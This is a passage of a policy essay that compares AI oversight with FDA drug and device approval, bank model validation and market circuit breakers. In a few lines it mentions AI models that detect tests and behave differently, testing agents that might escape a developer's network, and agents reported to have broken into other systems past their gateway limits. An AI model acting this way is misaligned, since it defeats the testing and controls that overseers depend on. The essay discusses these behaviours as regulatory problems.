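Other results were clearer. Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and both groups had the same low rate of false alarms. In earlier analyses of the trial, summarised in ICT Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), radiologists using AI had 44 per cent less reading to do and detected 29 per cent more cancers. For a health service short of radiologists, these are good reasons to adopt the software even if the interval-cancer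 rate stays the same.

MASAI tested a procedure in which radiologists still read the scans, so it provides little evidence about how the software would perform alone. The final results came out in January 2026, almost five years after the first women joined, which is slow by the standards of AI development.

### Where a model differs from a pill

Tecfidera capsules contain the same compound from year to year, but AI developers keep changing their models, so a trial's results may apply to a version that no longer exists. An agency can require a developer to keep the approved version unchanged, but then the developer can't fix known faults. Even an unchanged system can get worse when its surroundings change, such as when a hospital buys new scanners that produce slightly different images. Monitoring after approval can detect a decline caused by either an update or a change in surroundings.

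A medicine also has a stated use and dose. Tecfidera is for adults with relapsing forms of multiple sclerosis, who take 120 milligrams twice a day for a week and 240 milligrams twice a day after that. General-purpose models have no such limits. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that the company that builds a base model may not know how others will adapt it or for what purpose. A trial of the model's answers about multiple sclerosis would not show whether its tax advice was sound.

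The usual reply is to approve each product for one purpose without requiring approval for the underlying model. AI Now largely agrees. It thinks the FDA's approach works best for finished applications, and that listing a base model's potential harms in advance may be impossible. American doctors can prescribe drugs for purposes the FDA never approved, so a medicine's label does not fully restrict its use. But a patient still needs a prescription, whereas anyone can ask a chatbot about anything. Narrow approval therefore suits breast screening and perhaps hiring, where a company sells a product for a known task. It does little about people who use a general model to help build a weapon, because nobody will apply for approval of that use.

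A medicine cannot detect that it is being tested, but patients and doctors can be influenced by knowing who received it, so trials use placebos to keep both from finding out. This does not always work. In the Tecfidera trials, 40 per cent of patients on the drug had flushing, compared with 6 per cent on the placebo, so many could probably guess what they were taking. Some AI models may themselves detect a test and behave differently, which a placebo cannot prevent. Testers can try to make the test look like ordinary use, for example by replaying real requests from the previous month. This is fairly easy for chatbot questions, but much harder when testing what an agent would do if it found a way out of its developer's network, since testers cannot safely give it a real one.

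As far as anyone can tell, the MASAI trial did not have this problem. Software that only reads scans has little information from which to detect that it is in a trial, and detecting this would not help it do anything its training rewards. The comparison with medicines works well for such systems, but less well as systems become more general and more capable.

Monitoring after approval is meant to catch much of what trials miss, and in some ways it could work better for AI than for medicines. According to Tecfidera's label, doctors and patients report side effects voluntarily, from a population of uncertain size, so nobody can reliably estimate how common they are. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can record every request and answer, but it may not learn what happened afterwards, such as whether someone followed bad advice and fell ill.

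But AI Now finds that the FDA's power peaks before approval, when a company cannot sell its product without the agency's consent, and drops sharply once the product is on the market. An agency that approves AI on thin evidence because it plans to monitor the results is copying the weakest part of the FDA's system. That may be acceptable for reversible harms, but not for catastrophes.

Medicines and AI systems can also differ in who bears the risk. A patient who takes Tecfidera gets both the benefits and the side effects, but when an employer buys a hiring model, the employer gets the benefits and the applicants it wrongly rejects bear the harm. AI Now calls the two groups users and subjects. A regulator would need a trial that measured the effects on applicants as well as employers' satisfaction.

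### Approving changes in advance

The FDA regulates medical devices as well as medicines, and those devices include software, such as programs that read scans. A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the agency before significantly changing a device. That would be a heavy burden on makers of software that improves with every retraining. Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

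The agency's current advice on these plans for AI is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. The plans are optional, and the advice is not binding. A plan has three parts, which agency staff explained to manufacturers in FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a January webinar on the previous version:

1. A description of the planned modifications. The manufacturer lists a small number of specific changes, such as retraining on new scans to improve accuracy. It states whether each one will happen automatically or by hand, and whether it will apply everywhere or only at some hospitals. The changes should generally keep the device within its approved purpose.
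2. A modification protocol. For each change, the manufacturer sets out how it will collect and manage the data, how it will retrain the model, how it will test the result and how it will deliver the update. It has to fix the passing score in advance.
3. An impact assessment. The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change compared with the original device, explains how the protocol reduces the risks, and considers what the changes might do in combination.

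The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Once it has authorised both, the manufacturer can make a listed change without returning to the agency if it follows the protocol and the new version passes. The manufacturer records the change in its own files and should tell users. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the August version also includes a flowchart for these decisions and explains when a change still requires a new submission.

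The webinar gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers while a doctor examines a patient. The manufacturer sells it with a drug that makes tissue show up in the images. The plan lets the manufacturer make the software faster, as long as its accuracy does not fall below a set level.

| Later change | In the plan? | Passes the agreed tests? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
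| Retraining makes the software 20 per cent faster and equally accurate | Yes | Yes | The manufacturer releases it and records the change |
| Retraining makes it faster, but it misses too many cancers | Yes | No | The plan does not cover it, and releasing it would probably require a new submission |
| The software is to work with a different dose of the imaging drug | No | Does not apply | The manufacturer must make a new submission |

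The first and last rows come from the webinar, and the middle one follows from the same rules. A different dose could change how every image looks, and the FDA has seen no evidence of how the software performs on such images. The new version might be excellent, but the manufacturer has to show that before selling it.

Comparing each version with the original device is a sensible precaution. Suppose the software at first catches 90 per cent of cancers, and an update passes if it is no more than one percentage point worse than the version before. After ten updates, the software could catch only 80 per cent without having failed a comparison. If every update has to be within one point of the original, it can't fall below 89 per cent.

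At least for narrow products, plans of this kind largely answer the objection that AI systems change and medicines do not, because the agency approves a range of future devices and a way of checking them. But the manufacturer runs the tests and keeps the records, so a plan offers little protection against cheating unless inspectors look at those records.

Such a plan would be hard to write for a general-purpose model. The FDA wants specific changes that the manufacturer can test, but a developer that retrains a chatbot to write better code may also unintentionally change how it answers medical questions, and not know where to look for the effects. If a company builds a medical product on someone else's model, the supplier may also change that model on its own schedule. The company can ask for a fixed version in its contract, but the supplier may eventually stop offering it.

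Manufacturers may also want a language model to judge which of several updates is best, since doctors' time is expensive. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's advice on change plans sets no standard for validating such judges. A 2026 FDA discussion paper on devices that use generative AI suggests that manufacturers could retest modified devices against benchmarks, and raises the question of how to evaluate an AI agent that supervises another system. It does not specify what evidence should support an update that a model has chosen. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* would require independent clinical evidence before such an update reaches patients. It acknowledges that much of the research on AI judges is preliminary, but the proposal still seems prudent because an AI judge may share the device's errors.

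### Disagreement within the FDA

The FDA acknowledges in its own documents that the AI devices it has authorised often have limited explainability, according to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. FDA officials have disagreed more openly about the related question of whether a drug company may use an unexplained model to produce evidence about a drug.

Pink Sheet's *AI And The 'Black Box' Problem* reports that several officials at a 2024 meeting were fairly relaxed about opaque models. Tala Fakhouri, who worked on AI policy in the FDA's drug centre, said she had heard people claim that models have to be explainable, but that not all of them are. How much the agency asks for would depend on what the model is for and how risky it is. She cared more about transparency, meaning knowing what data the company had used and why it had chosen its method. In Burrell's terms, she wanted to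 end the opacity that comes from secrecy but would accept some that comes from complexity.

Hussein Ezzeldin, from the centre that regulates vaccines and other biological products, said that a model nobody understands will be "a hard pill to swallow" if it is the only evidence, but that agreement between its output and other data is a form of validation. Another official, whom Pink Sheet does not name, objected to treating the matter as all or nothing. She gave the example of SSRI antidepressants. Researchers have established that these drugs block the reabsorption of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, but she said "we have no clue" how that relieves depression.

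Hilary Marston, the FDA's chief medical officer, was more worried. According to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Opinions Vary On AI's Black Box Issues. Will Uncertainty Follow?*, she said a black box could be a problem because the agency's reviewers like to redo the analyses in an application.

The officials may disagree less than their tone suggests. If a company gives reviewers its model and data, they can rerun the analysis and see whether they get the same answer, even if they don't understand how the model works. To that extent Marston is objecting to secrecy, and the transparency Fakhouri demands would partly meet that objection. Part of it would remain, because reviewers who redo a statistical analysis often change one of its assumptions to see whether the conclusion still holds, and a neural network comes with no list of assumptions to change. They can still alter its inputs or test it on patients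 from a different hospital, much as a bank's validation staff test a credit model that somebody else built.

Ezzeldin's condition is the most useful of these positions for AI in general, because it ties the need for explanation to the strength of the other evidence. A trial with more than 100,000 women supports the breast-screening software, so it hardly matters that nobody can explain each of its ratings. The evidence for a new general-purpose model is much weaker if the developer offers only its own test results, and the model may have recognised that it was being tested. A regulator then has good reason to ask for an explanation, and to restrict what the model may do if the developer can't give one.

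## How financial regulators handle models and trading programs

Long before chatbots existed, banks and brokers were running software that outsiders could not fully check. Their regulators read some of the code, but mostly they penalise banks whose models give wrong results, expect banks to employ people who challenge the models, and set fixed limits on trading programs.

### Counting the days a model was wrong

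Every day, a large bank estimates how much its traders could lose by the next day. The usual estimate is value at risk (VaR). At the 99 per cent level, VaR is the loss the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Supervisors let approved banks use their own models to work out how much capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) they need. Capital is expensive, so a bank gains from a model that makes its trading look safe.

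The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that writes standards for countries to adopt, set out a way to check banks' risk models in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). A supervisor compares the model's loss estimate for each day with what the bank actually made or lost, and counts the "exceptions", the days when the loss was bigger than the estimate. Over 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate model should have 2.5 exceptions on average.

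Some accurate models will have more through bad luck. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For zero to four exceptions this gives 8.1, 20.5, 25.7, 21.5 and 13.4 per cent, which add up to 89.2 per cent. An accurate model therefore has about an 11 per cent chance of five or more. The committee calculated the same figures for models that are too optimistic, and no cut-off separated the good models from the bad ones reliably. It therefore set up three zones:

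| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Accurate model (covers 99% of days) | Model that covers 98% | Model that covers 97% | Capital multiplier now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 1.50 |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow, now called amber | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 2.00 |

The multipliers come from the Basel Committee's current standard, *Internal models approach*. Supervisors can increase them for other weaknesses. A bank that estimates its trading risk at $2 billion needs about $3 billion of capital in the green zone and $4 billion in the red. The 1996 multipliers were twice as high, running from 3 to 4, so moving from green to red also raised the capital requirement by a third.

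In the yellow zone, the Basel Committee put the burden of proof on the bank. The bank has to show that nothing is wrong with its model, for example by producing separate results for each part of its trading business. This is a good arrangement for an opaque system, because the party that knows most about the model has to explain it.

The penalty does not fully offset the benefit of underestimating risk, though. If trading results follow a normal curve, a model that covers 97 per cent of days gives estimates about a fifth too low. Using the probabilities in the table, its average multiplier would be about 1.82, against 1.53 for an accurate model, so the bank would still hold about 4 per cent less capital on average. A more serious threat is that the supervisor can forbid the bank to use the model at all. Individual trading desks face a similar threat: a desk with more than 12 exceptions in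 a year at the 99 per cent level has to use a standard formula.

The Basel Committee has also closed some easy ways to cheat. A day with missing figures counts as an exception. The bank must compare its estimates with both its actual profit or loss and what it would have made or lost by leaving the previous evening's positions unchanged. The higher count of exceptions applies, because gains from trading during the day could otherwise hide a bad estimate.

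Backtesting works because banks get a result every day. Like other tests that count failures, it provides very little evidence about rare ones. If a model estimated the loss that a bank would exceed once in 1,000 days, and the estimate was right, the bank would have a 78 per cent chance of going a year without exceeding it. If such losses were twice as common as estimated, the chance would still be 61 per cent. The count also excludes the size of each loss, although supervisors may take that into account. If an AI developer forecast how often its agents would exceed their permissions, a regulator could use the same method to check the forecast.

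### The London Whale

In January 2012 a trading unit of JPMorgan in London was exceeding its value-at-risk (VaR) limits. It had built up enormous positions in derivatives tied to the risk that companies would default, and other traders called one of its staff the London Whale. At the end of the month the unit switched to a new VaR model, and its reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million in a day, although its positions were much the same. A US Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that the switch ended the breach of the limits and let the traders take on more risk.

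JPMorgan's internal investigation found that the new model ran on a series of spreadsheets, with staff copying figures from one to the next by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made markets look about half as volatile as they were. The bank went back to the old model in May, when it disclosed the first losses. Losses came to at least $6.2 billion in total, and the bank paid about $1 billion in fines.

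A proper backtest would probably have caught this. If the old estimate was about right and results follow a normal curve, halving it raises the expected number of exceptions from 2.5 a year to about 31. But the formal count covers twelve months, and the money would have been gone before a year of results had come in. Delays like this can destabilise a feedback loop. The current Basel standard asks for a year of backtesting results before a supervisor approves a model, which helps if someone examines them. By JPMorgan's own account, its model review group had asked for only limited backtesting and had not looked hard enough at the results.

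### Paying people to find fault

In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, which supervises national banks) issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, asking banks to subject their models to "effective challenge". This meant criticism by people who had not built the models, and who had enough knowledge to find faults and enough standing to get them fixed. According to the opinion essay *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* in American Banker, the guidance was a response to the 2008 financial crisis, before which banks had relied on models that underestimated how much losses would coincide.

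In April 2026 the agencies replaced their earlier guidance with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge, with the same emphasis on expertise, independence and influence. It also keeps outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with what happened and includes backtesting. It no longer tells banks to review their models at least once a year, and instead lets the timing depend on the model. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, an entity-based threshold.

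The Federal Reserve is also more relaxed about theory. A validator, the person who checks a model, would traditionally ask whether it rests on sound economic or statistical reasoning. The Federal Reserve accepts that for some models it may be more practical to use interpretability measures or to compare the model with others. Suppose a new credit model uses 800 pieces of information about each applicant, and no theory explains how they combine. The validator can run it beside the bank's old scorecard and find, say, 3,000 people whom only the new model would accept. If the new model predicts that 4 per cent of them will default, the bank should see about 120 defaults. If it lends to them and 300 default, the validator can tell, without understanding how the model works, that it is wrong about the applicants whose risk it was meant to predict better.

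Models that rely on common data or assumptions may share a mistake, and SR 26-2 tells banks to consider that risk. It also says they should validate models they buy, even when the vendor keeps the code secret. A bank that buys such a model is in much the same position as an employer that buys a hiring model, except that the bank has staff whose job is to test its models.

Banks face few direct consequences for departing from the guidance. SR 26-2 states that it sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though a footnote lets supervisors act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. SR 11-7 was also officially guidance, but American Banker notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that it was a rule, and banks treated it as one. A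 validator who wants to delay a profitable model now has less to threaten colleagues with, which matters because the JPMorgan reviewers lacked influence at least as much as they lacked skill.

### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 covers ordinary statistical models and most older kinds of AI. A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to decide what controls these systems need.

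The case for the exclusion is that the old framework did not fit. SR 11-7 assumed that a model produces a number for a stated purpose, and that someone can later compare that number with the actual result. A language model that drafts a letter to a customer produces no such number. Rules written for language models in April might also have been out of date by autumn. *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), a blog post from the financial software group FINOS, says the exclusion is "not a retreat", since the agencies planned to ask for comments before going further. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future".

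The essay in American Banker acknowledges that the old framework was a poor fit but criticises the agencies for removing it without replacing it. Under SR 11-7, each model had a named owner, an independent validator and a threshold for acceptable performance. Agents often work in chains, with each agent's output feeding the next, so an early mistake can spread without any particular person being responsible for it. A later essay there, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must address these risks even if the guidance omits them.

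Supervisors kept asking banks about AI. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reported by early July that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks about AI governance, vendors and kill switches in routine examinations. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

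The OCC then partly filled the gap. On 4 November it issued a framework for its examiners, OCC (2026), which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026), titled with the administration's name for AI. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems. In it, the OCC suggests matching controls to the consequences of failure, the power a bank has given the system and the amount of human oversight, with less weight on technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This approach seems right, and it is easier to apply than a test of sophistication because an examiner can look up what a system has permission to do.

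But the OCC's framework creates no new requirements for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). It applies only to OCC examiners, and most of its advice describes what a bank "may" do. Some politicians want stricter oversight. State attorneys general have asked Congress to take the opposite approach to the agencies that excluded agentic AI, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

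The exclusion looks defensible as a decision about SR 11-7 but weak as a policy on agents. Examiners now have decent questions to ask. It is much less clear what happens to a bank that gives bad answers, unless the failure is serious enough to count as unsafe or unsound.

### Stopping a market for five seconds

Trading programs can lose large sums before an examiner begins a review, so market regulators also use automatic limits. Two failures show what these limits can do.

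On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent. A joint report by the two federal market regulators traced the fall to a fund manager's program that began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2.32 p.m. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth, which raised the volume, so the volume rule sped up the program's selling instead of restraining it.

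At 2.45 p.m. the futures exchange's software detected that the next trades could push the price down too far, and stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to rise. In the share market, more than 20,000 trades had gone through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier level, some at a cent a share. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

People still argue about the cause. The futures exchange disputed the official account, which regulators took almost five months to publish, and prosecutors later charged a trader in London with manipulating the same market that day. The software needed only a price and a threshold to pause trading, so the pause did not depend on identifying the cause.

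The existing exchange-wide halt did not take effect on the day because it required a fall of 10 per cent. Regulators have since lowered the threshold. A fall in the S&P 500 of 7 or 13 per cent from the previous close now stops American share trading for 15 minutes, unless it is late in the day, and a fall of 20 per cent stops trading until the next morning. Falls of 7 per cent halted trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Individual shares also have price bands, and trading in a share pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of its band.

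Halts can also make a panic worse if their thresholds are badly chosen. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading after a fall of 5 per cent and closed the market for the day after 7 per cent. Because the two thresholds were so close together, investors who saw the first halt had a strong reason to sell before the second. The market closed early on two of the first four days, once after less than half an hour of trading, and the regulator then suspended the scheme.

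### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares. On 1 August 2012 it started using new software to route orders to exchanges. A technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and that server still held an old function which Knight had not used since 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched this function on, so the old code ran and kept sending orders without registering that they had already gone through.

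In 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The exchange cancelled the trades in only six of the stocks, and getting out of its positions cost Knight more than $460 million. Investors put $400 million into the company within days, and a competitor acquired it the following year.

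A rule against this was already in force. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, had adopted the market access rule in November 2010. It requires any broker with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that block orders before they go out if they would take the broker or a customer past a preset financial limit, or if their price or size looks like a mistake. The broker must run the controls itself, even when the orders come from a customer's program, but the rule does not cover how that program decides what to trade.

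The SEC found that Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The positions grew to more than 3,000 times that limit. At their average rate of growth, a working limit would have stopped the program in about a second. Knight paid $12 million in the first case under the rule. Inspectors therefore learn little from reading that a firm has a limit, and should ask to see it block a test order.

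Since January 2018, the European Union has also required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once, on any or all exchanges. The firms must also be able to tell which program and which person or client each order came from. These requirements would have been useful to Knight, whose staff spent much of the 45 minutes looking for the fault and at one point made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working.

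A kill switch has two drawbacks that an automatic limit avoids. Somebody has to decide to use it, and may hesitate because switching off a system that is working properly is also expensive. The switch cancels only orders that have not yet gone through, so if Knight had pressed one after ten minutes, it would still have owned everything it had bought by then.

### Which AI systems could have such limits

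These limits work in markets because every order has to pass through a broker and an exchange, where a few lines of ordinary code can block it. Price, size and money are numbers, so a limit on them needs little interpretation. And a pause usually does less damage than letting a faulty program run. Some uses of AI share all of these features, and others hardly any:

| Use of AI | One gateway? | A number to limit? | Can it stop safely? |
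|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays a company's suppliers | Yes, the bank | Yes, money per payment and per day | Usually |
| Agents on a developer's own servers | Yes, if the network is secure | Partly, such as copies running or data sent out | Usually |
| Hiring model | Yes, the employer's system | Only across many applicants | Yes |
| Chatbot that might help build a weapon | Yes, the developer's servers | No, one answer may be too many | Yes |
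| Model that people have downloaded | No | Nobody can enforce one | No |

An AI agent that makes payments is the closest match to a trading program. If the bank only blocked payments above €500, the agent could still send a hundred payments of €499, so the bank also needs to limit the daily total. The market access rule similarly requires a limit across all of a broker's orders. Neither limit would detect a payment to the wrong supplier, but they would cap the loss until somebody noticed the mistake.

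For the hiring model, an employer could have software hold back all rejections when the recommendation rates of two groups differ by more than five percentage points over the last 1,000 applicants. This check would be slower than a trading halt and would sometimes be triggered by chance, but unlike a yearly audit, it would act before the applicants received their rejections.

A trading program has no way of getting past the restrictions at its gateway, but the OpenAI agents that broke into other systems this summer got past theirs. A developer therefore has to keep such limits out of the agent's reach and test them against an agent that is trying to get around them.

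Stopping safely may be the hardest condition to meet. Stock exchanges have traditionally closed every night, so their users know how to manage without them for a few hours. A hospital that depends on software to sort its emergency patients gets no such practice, so a regulator that wants to be able to halt the software has to require the hospital to keep a working alternative from the start.
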